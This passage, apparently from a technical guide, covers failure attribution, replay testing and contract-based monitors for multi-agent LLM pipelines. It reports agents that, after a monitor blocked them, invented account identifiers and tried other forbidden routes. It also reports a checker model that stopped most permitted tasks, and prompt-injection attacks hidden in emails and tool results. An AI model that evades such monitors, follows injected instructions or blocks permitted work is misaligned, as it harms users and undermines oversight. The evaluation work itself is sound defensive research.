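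The shares of the three categories in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) come from an earlier version with just over 200 traces. The examples apply the mode definitions from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) to the financial pipeline.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.77% | The writer ignores the 500-word limit |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.94% | The analyst guesses which year a figure belongs to instead of asking |
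| Task verification | 21.30% | The reviewer approves a wrong figure |

The shares add up to 100 percent even though one run can have several failures, so they are shares of the recorded failures, not of the runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also quote the MAST study's observation that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", so a labeled failure did not necessarily cause its run to fail.

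*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one case of verification failure in a sequential pipeline. The pipeline gave a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

The model's labels also contain errors. The Stanford page reports their agreement with human experts as a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If a person and the model each find a certain failure in 10 percent of traces, a kappa of 0.77 means that they disagree on about 4 percent of all traces, and that the person did not find the failure in about one in five of the traces where the model did. These labels can show which failures are common in the collection, but counts of rare ones are much less reliable.

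A larger sample from the same frameworks still wouldn't show how often deployed systems fail in each way, because the shares depend on which frameworks and tasks the researchers chose. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an example in ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. Replies from outside services carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6 percent of the tasks that the researchers could classify. The first figure therefore doesn't show that these replies are unusually dangerous.

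The agents in the systems studied for MAST also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some modes, such as loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Developers can still use the 14 modes as a checklist when they read their own traces, and their own counts will be a much better guide to what needs fixing than MAST's.

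### Which error counts as the decisive one

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and some of them make no difference. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, therefore define a decisive error by what would happen if someone corrected it. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, leave all earlier steps unchanged, and call the resulting run τ′. The error is decisive if

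Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts.

In the swapped-digits run, correcting the researcher's $421 million to $412 million lets the analyst find the 0.7 percent fall, and the report comes out right. But correcting the revenue and adding the 0.7 percent fall in the analyst's text would also fix the report, and so would correcting the writer's text. All three steps therefore satisfy the formula, although the analyst and the writer did their jobs properly. Only the rule about the earliest step singles out the researcher.

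Now suppose the analyst also divides debt by revenue when the task asked for debt divided by equity. Correcting only the revenue or only the ratio still leaves the report wrong if everything else happens as before. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the steps after a correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness", which makes the researcher's error decisive. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the later steps run without this adjustment, so the run has no decisive error if the analyst repeats its mistake.

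Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account which agents are supposed to catch errors. If the reviewer has the filing and is supposed to check every figure, failure becomes inevitable only when the reviewer approves the report, so they would blame the reviewer.

| Failed run | Zhang and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
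|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong revenue, and no later agent has the filing | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| Wrong revenue and, separately, a wrong ratio | Researcher | None, if the analyst repeats its mistake | Researcher |
| Wrong revenue, and the reviewer fails to check it against the filing | Researcher | Researcher | Reviewer |

A developer would probably want to fix both agents in the last two runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several valid explanations, and its benchmark keeps the step each annotator chose and their reasoning. A list of corrections that would have helped is more useful for repairs than the name of one agent.

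### The 2025 benchmark and its three methods

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question. The other system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents and supplied 58 of the runs. The questions required work such as searching the web and reading files.

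Three experts labeled each run with the agent and step responsible for its failure. This took 84.3 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run. Before discussing the labels, each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having a model read the logs:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
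- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

Step-by-step checking and binary search both break the problem into easier questions, but one wrong answer ruins the result. If a model checks the steps in order and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, it has only a 23 percent chance (0.95²⁹) of reaching an error at step 30. Binary search on a log of 32 steps takes five decisions. If the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it finds the responsible step 33 percent of the time.

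The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for the responsible step. On Magentic-One's longer logs, no method found the right step more than 8.77 percent of the time, and some results were worse than random guessing. Even models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were too inaccurate for practical use.

### Newer scores and which of them are comparable

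EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, has the highest published score for finding the responsible step on Who&When. It first finds where the failure became visible, then traces back through the steps that supplied the information used there. A model marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where one corrected it. EMFA also runs a separate search for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. It narrows the search to at most four candidates, and the model judges which repair would have made the run succeed.

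In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of under ten million parameters to score every agent and step. They trained it on runs from TracerTraj, a collection built by replaying runs and injecting known faults. They also gave the small model's scores to larger models as suggestions.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. These came from newly recorded runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and a single agent that repairs software.

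| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Best of the 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| | ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's suggestions | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| | EMFA | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| TracerTraj, 790 runs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| | ASCon alone | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
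| | Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| | Full traces and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

(The EMFA row combines separate results for the two parts of Who&When, 50.0 percent of steps in CaptainAgent's runs and 32.8 percent in Magentic-One's.)

Scores on the same logs are roughly comparable. They differ mainly in which model did the judging and whether it was given the right answer to the question. The 2025 figures average results with and without the answer, while EMFA worked without it, so the comparison if anything understates EMFA's lead over them. EMFA's lead over the previous best method is much less certain, because on Magentic-One's logs EMFA found the responsible step in 19 of 58 runs and that method found it in 17.

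EMFA's result also depends on the model. It found 50.0 percent of the responsible steps in CaptainAgent's runs with GPT-4o but about 40 percent with three newer open models, possibly because Liao and colleagues developed their prompts with GPT-4o. For a team using another model, the lower figure is the safer estimate until the team has tested EMFA on its own logs.

Scores from different collections can't be ranked against each other, as ASCon's results show. Its accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell from 63.3 percent on TracerTraj to 20.1 percent on Who&When. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no special training, fell only from 32.7 to 22.3 percent. Who&When is therefore somewhat harder, but most of ASCon's drop probably occurred because it had learned traits specific to its training runs.

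ASCon's suggestions were still useful. On Who&When, DeepSeek alone found the right step in 41 runs and ASCon alone in 37. With those suggestions, DeepSeek found it in 80, more than the two totals combined, so in some runs it must have picked a step that neither had ranked first on its own. A small model that produces a shortlist may be useful even when its first choice is usually wrong.

TraceElephant's scores are not comparable with those on Who&When because the two benchmarks define the responsible step differently. Within TraceElephant, adding the agents' inputs and information about prompts, tools and system design raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 17 to 30.3 percent with the same judge. Removing only the inputs lowered it to 19 percent, and removing only the system information lowered it to 23 percent. The inputs are therefore the better choice for a team that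 has to decide what to record first. In all these TraceElephant results, the judge knew the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy on full traces was 26.1 percent.

Errors near the start of a run were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found the right step for 8 percent of early errors, 19 percent of those in the middle and 52 percent of late ones. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later, while the text around the mistake looks normal.

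A fixed pipeline of four agents is an easier case than any of these benchmarks, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Tracing a wrong figure may not require a model. Once someone has looked up the correct revenue in the filing, a simple search can find the first stage whose text contains the wrong one. Judgement is needed when the log contains several oddities and it isn't clear which of them caused the failure.

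### Replaying the run from a corrected step

A model can find a step that looks wrong by reading a log, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a finished log can't show whether the step caused the failure or merely occurred in the same run. EMFA's last stage has the same limit, because the model judges whether a repair would have worked only by reading the log. To find out whether the step caused the failure, the developer has to correct it and rerun the rest of the pipeline.

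*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes how a program can replay a recorded run with a correction at a chosen step. The program restarts the system on the original task. Until the chosen step, whenever an agent calls a model or a tool, the program checks that the call matches the record and returns the recorded reply. It then applies the correction, and everything after that runs live, so only the part before the correction is sure to match the original run.

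*DoVer* (2025) adds a search for what to correct. A model reads the log, suggests which step was faulty and writes an edit for it. The system then runs again from that step with the edit applied, and DoVer compares the new result with the old one.

A single successful replay proves little, because the live part can turn out differently by chance. Testing a correction takes repeated replays from the same point, both with and without it. Suppose the pipeline succeeds in 18 of 20 replays with the correction. If it also succeeds in 15 of 20 without it, the original failure was mostly bad luck. If it succeeds in only 2 of 20 without it, the correction clearly matters.

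At the prices assumed earlier, having a model read the log of a four-stage run costs about $0.11. One replay from the researcher's corrected notes costs $0.12, because the analyst, writer and reviewer have to run again. Replay costs more in total mainly because it has to be done more than once.

| | Reading the log | Replaying from a corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | The trace | The trace, a working copy of the pipeline and a correct replacement text |
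| Cost in the example | $0.11 | $4.80 for 20 runs with the correction and 20 without |
| What it can support | This step looks wrong | Correcting this step raises the success rate from 10 to 90 percent |

Replay can also show that a run contains two separate errors. The tester compares four versions of the run, correcting neither error, only the revenue, only the ratio, or both. If only the last version succeeds, each error was enough to spoil the report. Twenty runs of each version cost about $8. A tester who tried only one correction at a time would see every replay fail and might wrongly conclude that neither agent was at fault.

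Replay shows where a repair would work, but not which agent was at fault. Giving the writer a corrected version of the analyst's text would correct the swapped-digits report, even though the analyst had divided correctly. The developer still has to decide which agent should make the repair.

Chen and colleagues' replay test was more limited. For up to three suspected steps, they changed the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake and watched the next three steps. They didn't run the task to the end, because many tasks would have failed later for other reasons. The test therefore shows whether the agent's behaviour improves over those three steps, but not whether the run would have succeeded. Replay raised the number of correctly identified steps from 67 to 73 out of 220, so the fuller traces helped much more.

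Restoring the starting point exactly can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, then continued from the saved copies. The copies looked identical to the originals, and five copies of the same state always behaved alike. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The copies had left out the position in the computer's random number sequence, and saving it removed the differences.

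The experiment used no language model and the final grade never changed, so it is unclear how much such differences matter for real agents. But the differences do show that comparing copies with one another isn't enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend replaying the run without a correction and reporting how often the replay matches the original. They found no replay method that reports this figure. A team that rents its model usually has to compare success rates over repeated runs instead of expecting identical text.

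The financial pipeline is easy to replay because its agents only write text. If an earlier agent in another pipeline has already changed a customer's booking, correcting its message does not undo the change, so the next agent sees a message that contradicts the database. The tester also has to restore the database to its state before the mistake.

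## Checking agents one at a time and joining the results

To replay a failed run from a corrected step, a developer gives an agent a substitute for the previous agent's message. A component test makes the same substitution before anything has failed.

### Testing the analyst alone

To test the analyst in the financial pipeline, the tester keeps the analyst's prompt, model and settings as they are in use. A small program replaces the researcher and supplies messages from a file. These include fixed messages, which the tester wrote by hand, and recorded messages, which the real researcher wrote in earlier runs.

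Fixed messages give the tester control over rare cases. If one filing in 200 contains restated accounts, collecting 50 such cases means searching about 10,000 filings, but a tester can write 50 sets of notes about restated accounts directly. Recorded messages are better for testing the analyst on the untidy notes the real researcher produces, so a useful test set has both.

The program also replaces the analyst's tools with dummies that record each call without carrying it out. The tester can then check three things:

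| Check | Example for the analyst | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Each percentage comes with the two figures behind it | A rule |
| Facts | Revenue fell by 0.7 percent | A known answer, computed from the supplied table |
| Permitted actions | The analyst called no tool except the calculator | A rule applied to the trace |

The checks have to be separate because a perfectly formatted reply can still contain the wrong percentage.

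A tester can judge the analyst using only the table they supplied, while judging the final report requires knowing what the filing says. Whatever the filing says, the analyst's right answer is a fall of 0.7 percent if the table shows a change from $415 million to $412 million, and growth of 1.4 percent if it shows a change from $415 million to $421 million.

Tests with faulty inputs take more thought to write. When the table lacks the previous year's revenue, the tester can't calculate the expected answer and has to decide whether the analyst should stop, ask for the figure or report that it is missing. The prompt may not cover this case, so writing the test often exposes a gap in the instructions.

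### Choosing between a rule, a known answer and a model

A rule can serve as the oracle when a program can decide the question from the text or the trace alone. Such rules include a 500-word limit, a required field or a forbidden tool. Rules cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time, but each checks only the condition written into it. For example, a reply that names two wrong figures behind a percentage still passes the format rule in the table.

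A tester can check an output against a known answer when they built the input or an expert has labelled it, and when the right answer can take only a few forms. The tester still has to set the tolerance carefully. For example, the exact fall from 415 to 412 is 0.723 percent. An oracle that allows a relative error of 1 percent would reject the correctly rounded answer of 0.7 percent, because the two figures differ by about 3 percent in relative terms. For small changes, a tolerance in percentage points works better.

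A model judge is useful when many replies would be acceptable, as with the writer's narrative. The judge's task is easier if the tester gives it the writer's input and asks a narrow question, such as whether the narrative includes a cause missing from the analyst's notes. In the Boeing example, a judge asked that question could catch the invented supply-chain explanation without access to the filing. The tester still needs people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts to find out how often it is wrong.

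### When recorded messages go stale

A team that tests the analyst on old recordings of the researcher's notes can miss a rise in the analyst's failure rate after the researcher changes. Suppose the analyst makes no mistakes on notes that give figures in millions of dollars but gets 20 percent of notes in thousands wrong. The old researcher used thousands in 5 percent of its notes, so the analyst failed on 1 percent of all notes. The team then switches the researcher to a new model that uses thousands in 40 percent of its notes. The analyst now fails on 8 percent, but a component test on the old recordings still shows 1 percent.

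A team that retests only the agents it has edited would miss this, because nobody changed the analyst. Storing the researcher's version with each recording at least lets the team see the mismatch. After changing the researcher, the team can run the new version on the same filings and compare the new notes with the old ones for units, length and missing fields. At the earlier price of $0.04 per stage, 300 new notes cost $12.

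If only the mix of notes has changed, the team can reuse its old results by multiplying the failure rate for each kind of note by that kind's new share. Here that gives 20 percent of 40 percent, or 8 percent. If the new researcher writes a kind of note that the old one never produced, such as nested lists, the team has to run the analyst on the new notes.

### A staged evaluation at Microsoft

Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) describes tests of a question-answering system for a large company. A router agent decides which specialist agents should handle a question. Those agents retrieve documents and write the answer. Experts in the subject supplied a separate oracle for each stage:

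| Stage | What the experts supplied | How the team scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The agents that should handle the question | Agreement with the experts' choice |
| Retrieval | The right documents and passages | Share of retrieved documents that were relevant, share of relevant documents retrieved, and similarity of passages |
| Generation | A reference answer | Similarity to the reference, support in the retrieved text, and factual accuracy |

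The team scored retrieval and generation only for questions that the router had classified correctly. A billing agent that receives a technical question will retrieve the wrong documents, and counting this as a retrieval error would lead developers to fix the billing agent instead of the router. The team also had people judge a sample of the answers to calibrate the automatic scores.

Some of the known answers became outdated. The experts had listed the web pages a search should find, but pages move, and other pages may contain equally good information. The team therefore stopped requiring the exact address for web searches and compared the retrieved passages and final answers instead.

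The team raised routing accuracy from the 70s to the high 80s, in percent, by concentrating on the most damaging kinds of routing error. Microsoft gives no comparable figures for retrieval or generation, and it is unclear which measure of accuracy improved. The choice of measure matters. In the sample data published with the scoring program, the router chose exactly the right agents for two of the three scored questions and missed one of two agents for the third. The share of exact matches is 67 percent, but the weighted F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct choices, is 87 percent. The program drops a fourth question, labelled "unknown", so the router's wrong choice there doesn't count against it.

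If later stages are scored only on correctly routed questions, improving the router can lower their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router sends 70 of 100 questions to the right place and retrieval succeeds on 63 of them, or 90 percent. A better router gets those 70 right plus 18 harder ones, and retrieval succeeds on nine of the 18. Retrieval's score falls to 72 out of 88, or 82 percent, although the retrieval agent hasn't changed and more questions get through both stages. Testing retrieval on a fixed set of questions, with the correct routing supplied by hand, would avoid this.

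The generation score also mixes retrieval errors with generation errors, because the team did not limit it to questions where retrieval succeeded. An agent that faithfully summarises the wrong document gives a wrong answer even though it did its own step correctly. Giving the agent the experts' documents would isolate its errors.

### Adding up the failure rates

A team that has tested each agent separately may want to make a claim about the whole pipeline. The simplest method is to add the failure rates:

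P(at least one stage fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Here pᵢ is the rate at which stage i fails when all the earlier stages have worked correctly. The share of runs with a failure is at most this sum, and may be lower because a run in which two stages fail may count twice. This is true whether or not the stages tend to fail on the same filings. If each of six stages fails at most one-sixth of 1 percent of the time, at least 99 percent of runs have no failure at any stage.

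Showing this takes many calls. The team needs 95 percent confidence in all six claims together, so it divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error by six and tests each stage at 99.17 percent confidence. By the clean-run formula, the number of calls per stage is

N ≥ ln(0.05/6) / ln(1 − 0.01/6) = 2,870.1.

These numbers are a direct application of the formula and come from no published study:

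| | Six separate component tests | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|
| What each test has to rule out | A failure rate of 0.167% at one stage | A failure rate of 1% for the pipeline |
| Clean tests needed | 2,871 per stage | 299 runs |
| Model calls, at one per stage | 17,226 | 1,794 |
| Cost at $0.04 per call | $689 | $72 |

The component tests need nearly ten times as many calls to support the same claim about the pipeline, and they are much harder to pass. Suppose each stage fails 0.05 percent of the time, which keeps the pipeline's failure rate at or below 0.3 percent. The chance that all 17,226 component calls pass is about 0.02 percent, while the chance that all 299 end-to-end runs pass is at least 41 percent. A team testing components separately would therefore have to allow some failures and make even more calls.

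Most of the extra cost comes from setting a separate limit for each stage. If the claim is only that the six rates add up to 1 percent or less, 300 clean calls per stage are enough. If the true sum were higher, all 1,800 calls would be clean less than 5 percent of the time. This costs about the same as testing end to end, but the limits on individual stages are much looser, because 300 clean calls rule out only rates above about 1 percent for any one stage.

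Separate limits also don't save calls when one agent changes. Testing the new agent to the same standard takes 2,871 calls, compared with 1,794 for a full new set of end-to-end runs. The next agent's recorded inputs may also be out of date.

End-to-end runs therefore need fewer calls than component tests to support a guarantee about how often the whole pipeline works. Component tests are still worth running because a failure points directly to one agent, the oracle is often simpler, and the tester can supply inputs that almost never occur naturally.

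### A contract for one handoff

Adding rates for separate agents makes sense only if the tester ran the analyst on the kind of input the researcher produces when its output is correct. An assume-guarantee contract makes this condition explicit. An agent satisfies its contract if its guarantee holds whenever its assumption does.

Suppose the researcher guarantees that every figure in its notes cites a page of the filing. The analyst assumes this and guarantees that every percentage comes with the two figures used to calculate it and their sources. The two agents are compatible if the researcher guarantees everything the analyst assumes. If the analyst also assumes that each figure comes with a currency, the researcher's guarantee is too weak, and a developer can see this by comparing the contracts before running either agent.

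A contract also helps identify which agent is at fault. If the researcher omits a source and the analyst then produces an unsourced percentage, only the researcher has broken its contract. But the analyst's contract assumes that the source is present, and when it is missing, the contract places no limit on what the analyst may write. The pipeline still needs a gate that detects the missing source and stops the message.

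How well the gate can do this depends on how the contract defines "has a source":

| Meaning of "has a source" | How to check it | Would it catch $421 million for $412 million? |
|---|---|---|
| A page number follows the figure | A rule | No |
| The figure appears on that page | A text search | Yes, unless 421 also appears there |
| The page gives that figure for that item and year | A person or a model | Yes, if the judgement is right |

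The last definition is the one the analyst needs, but no simple rule can check it.

### Contracts on tool calls

Tool calls are easier to check than prose because they have names, arguments and a definite order. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, a monitor that enforces contracts on these calls, in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. ContrAgent builds on open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where Xiao and Liu work.

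The developer starts with a policy document or rules written in ordinary language. A model translates them into formulas that use terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a person reviews the result. A formula for refunds might require approval first and set a limit of $42. ContrAgent uses the formula to track which requirements remain after each call. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, no later action could make the sequence acceptable, so ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs and returns the reason to the agent.

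Other rules can't be broken until the session ends. For example, an agent that must confirm every refund can still do so after its next action. ContrAgent leaves the requirement open, reminds the agent at the end and records a violation if the confirmation never comes. It can also apply the same contracts to recorded traces, so a team can use them for both component tests and the live system.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which checks whether agents follow procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and hotels. They used 40 tasks per area and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

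| | No procedure given | Procedure in the prompt | Second model checks each call | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks completed | 91% | 64% | 24% | 90% |
| Forbidden tasks blocked | 32% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Extra time per task | – | 0.9 s | 1.3 s | 0.14 s |

The second model was as good as ContrAgent at stopping forbidden tasks, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt blocked 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell from 90 to 68 percent, because a monitor that blocks bad calls doesn't make the agent more capable.

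Xiao and colleagues built their contracts from the structured procedures that SOPBench supplies. A team with only a prose manual would have to work out the rules first. The contracts also did less well on recorded runs, catching 75.1 percent of 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models and only 54.7 percent of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to requirements that their contracts didn't cover.

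*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a much worse outcome for blocking. In one study of customer-service tasks with two smaller open models, a monitor stopped up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents invented account identifiers and tried other forbidden routes. The survey rates this evidence as very uncertain because it comes from a single study. The models and tasks also differ from those behind the SOPBench result, so a team should measure completed tasks as well as blocked calls in its own system.

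### What the monitor missed and what it counted

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, calendar entries and other tool results. ContrAgent blocked calls that would send something to a recipient who appeared only in untrusted text and was not on a list of legitimate recipients. Across 22 models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Each check added 0.16 milliseconds.

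This result has two limitations. The list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a working system would not have. And because the experiment used recordings, an attack counted as stopped after the first block, so the results don't show what the agents would have tried next. The researchers also got a lower rate of 1.7 percent, but they tested those rules on the same attacks they had extracted them from, and they describe the figure as a diagnostic only.

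Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others affected its written reply, as the hidden sentence about a company's debts does.

A separate set of customer-service recordings shows how much the choice of rules affects a score. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the area. When Xiao and colleagues also required every attempt to follow the contracts, the share was zero. Nearly all the successful runs had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the shares were 59, 26 and 19 percent in the three areas. A team that reports only the number of violations could easily confuse minor ones, such as this formatting habit, with serious ones, such as an unauthorised refund.

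### Contracts that follow a value through several stages

ContrAgent supervises one agent at a time, and Xiao and colleagues leave joining contracts across agents to future work. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that make payments, send emails or take other actions outside the pipeline. Zheng and Yang are both founders of ZAST.AI, the company that published the paper's software.

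In CONTINUITY, each stage has a contract that lists its assumptions, its guarantees, the fields it must leave unchanged and the changes it may make. Before an action goes ahead, a program checks each changed field and checks that the earlier stages established every guarantee that a later stage relies on.

For example, one stage approves a payment to a merchant under a short name, and the next replaces that name with a bank account number. An attacker who controls the second stage can insert a different account number and sign the message with that stage's valid key. CONTINUITY therefore rejects the payment unless a signed statement from a trusted directory links the name to the account.

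Zheng and Yang also prove that if an earlier stage drops a field that a later decision depends on, two different cases can look identical to the later stage, which must then either stop or risk accepting the wrong one. In the financial pipeline, if the researcher's notes omit a restatement, the analyst can't treat the restated accounts differently, even with better instructions.

Zheng and Yang tested the software with 32 kinds of fault, such as a substituted destination or an expired permission. They created 20 variations of each fault in each of four areas of use, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None of the attacks took effect, whereas the strongest of six partial protections let 65.6 percent through. All 700 ordinary tasks went through, and the software referred all 200 unclear ones for further approval. Checking the evidence took a median of 4.2 milliseconds, and the whole process, including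 the final action, took 7.2 milliseconds.

The tests used no language model. The program inserted each harmful action directly, which is a sensible way to check a barrier that should hold whatever the model outputs. But the 20 variations of each case differed mainly in names, amounts and identifiers, so the 2,560 tests amount to only 128 distinct cases. Zheng and Yang designed the faults, the defences and the partial protections, which were not competing products. They warn against reading the zero as a real-world failure rate.

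Even a perfect version of CONTINUITY would not establish that the information it preserves is true. If the researcher misreads $412 million as $421 million and a trusted component records the filing as the source, CONTINUITY can ensure that $421 million reaches the last stage unchanged.

### What a proof covers and what it leaves to judgement

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, separate proof from judgement unusually clearly. In their system, an agent must attach a mathematical proof to every tool call, and a small program checks the proof before the call runs. Checking a proof is easy, though the agent may have to search hard to find one. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed conditions then hold throughout the task, even if the agent is malicious, and they have checked the theory in the proof language Lean.

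Their example is an agent that arranges a family's trip. It may spend at most €2,000 and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent can prove by arithmetic that a booking stays within the budget. Hotel ratings are a matter of opinion, so the family and the travel agency agree in advance on a model and a prompt that will rate hotels, and the contract treats the recorded rating as correct. The agent can then prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of 8, for example, but this doesn't prove that the family will like it.

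The same division runs through the financial pipeline:

| Statement | Support available |
|---|---|
| The researcher never called the email tool | Proof, if every tool call passes through the monitor |
| Every figure in the notes has a page number | A rule that checks each message |
| The page supports the figure | A judgement with a measured error rate |
| The report gives a fair account of the debts | A judgement with a measured error rate |

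The proofs also assume that the checking program works correctly, that the agent has no other way to act, and that the formal description of each tool matches what the tool does. If a booking tool charges a fee that its description omits, the agent can prove that it stayed within the budget and still overspend. Ciliberto and colleagues cover one agent under one contract and don't say how several such agents would work together.

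### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

For statements about text, a contract can include a failure rate. It might state that when the researcher's notes meet the analyst's assumption, the analyst computes every ratio correctly 99 percent of the time. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for such contracts in a position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Because a model's output varies, an unconditional guarantee is unrealistic. Probabilities also let developers combine evidence from different methods, such as a formal check on one part and repeated tests on another.

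Bensalem and colleagues apply the idea to a single agent with three layers of protection. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms and bring water if residents need it. One layer checks the plan against the instructions, another checks whether conditions in the building allow it, and a third controls the robot's movements. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole is safe with probability at least

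p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

This bound is the sum of failure rates in another form, and it also holds when the layers' failures are not independent. If each of three layers works correctly 99 percent of the time, the system is safe at least 97 percent of the time. If developers can measure each layer's success rate on cases that the earlier layers handled correctly, multiplying those rates gives the exact probability that all the layers work correctly.

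Another formula in the paper, which adds the chances that two layers fail together, is not a valid lower limit on safety as printed. It leaves out the chance that all three layers fail at once, which is realistic when they share a model. If all three fail on the same 5 percent of plans, the formula gives a minimum safety of 100 percent, but the true figure is 95 percent.

The paper reports no experiment, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is far from practical use. One obstacle is that no adequate measure exists for how far apart two messages are in meaning. They would need one for a contract to tolerate small departures from its assumptions with a correspondingly small loss of reliability. Counting changed characters is not enough, because changing 412 to 421 alters only two characters but can turn a fall in revenue into growth, while changing "$412 million" to "412,000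 thousand dollars" alters most of the characters and keeps the meaning the same.

Inputs also shift after testing. A new kind of filing can break an assumption, and a model can produce plans unlike any in the test set. When the model changes, the wording of the contract can stay the same, but the team has to estimate the probabilities again. Estimating them from long runs is difficult because each step depends on earlier ones, so the steps are not independent trials.

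Uncertainty also accumulates. If a team knows the failure rates of six stages only to within half a percentage point each, their sum could be off by three points, which is too imprecise to show that the total is below 1 percent. Bensalem and colleagues restrict their framework to single agents and consider covering messages between agents the most important remaining extension.

### The limits of formal verification

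Formal verification aims to prove that a system meets a specification in every case allowed by a mathematical model of the system. Someone first has to write that specification, and translating ordinary language into a formal one is unreliable. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o wrote planning problems in a formal language. Its syntax was valid in 96.1 percent of cases, but its meaning was right in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. A valid proof based on a mistranslated requirement can still approve an unsafe plan, so human review of the contracts matters more than the power of the proof software.

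Joining agents also makes checking harder. For one agent with finitely many states, a program can check many properties in a time that grows moderately with the number of states. When several agents act at once, the program has to consider combinations of their states. Six agents with ten states each have a million combinations. For standard kinds of property, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and no known method avoids exponential growth in checking time in the worst case.

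Questions about what a group of agents could achieve by working together can be harder still. If the agents can't see one another's internal state but remember everything they have observed, some of these questions are undecidable, meaning no program can answer all of them correctly. Dantas and colleagues consider these conditions the realistic case for language-model agents. The two multi-agent studies in their survey avoid the problem by treating the system as a single machine.

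A fixed pipeline is easier to check than these results suggest. Its agents take turns, so if they share no notes, a checker needs to consider only the active agent and the message it has received. The number of possible messages is still enormous, so a formal model usually has to reduce each one to a few properties, such as whether every figure has a source. The proof then covers only those properties of the text.

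Dantas and colleagues found no method that avoids false assurances, catches every violation, works on large systems, captures the intended meaning and still lets the agent do its job. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, mostly because each depends on one or two narrow studies. A single reviewer selected the studies, and a later check found 11 relevant papers that the survey had missed.

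Some narrower checks are already practical. The survey describes AgentProof, a tool that examines a workflow's diagram before the workflow runs. It found structural defects in 27 percent of 18 workflows, and 55 percent failed a rule requiring human approval. It took less than a second even for diagrams with 5,000 nodes. For the financial pipeline, such a tool could confirm that every report passes through the reviewer before reaching a client, but the team would still need tests to find out how often the reviewer approves a wrong figure.

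## Reports from development teams and deployed systems

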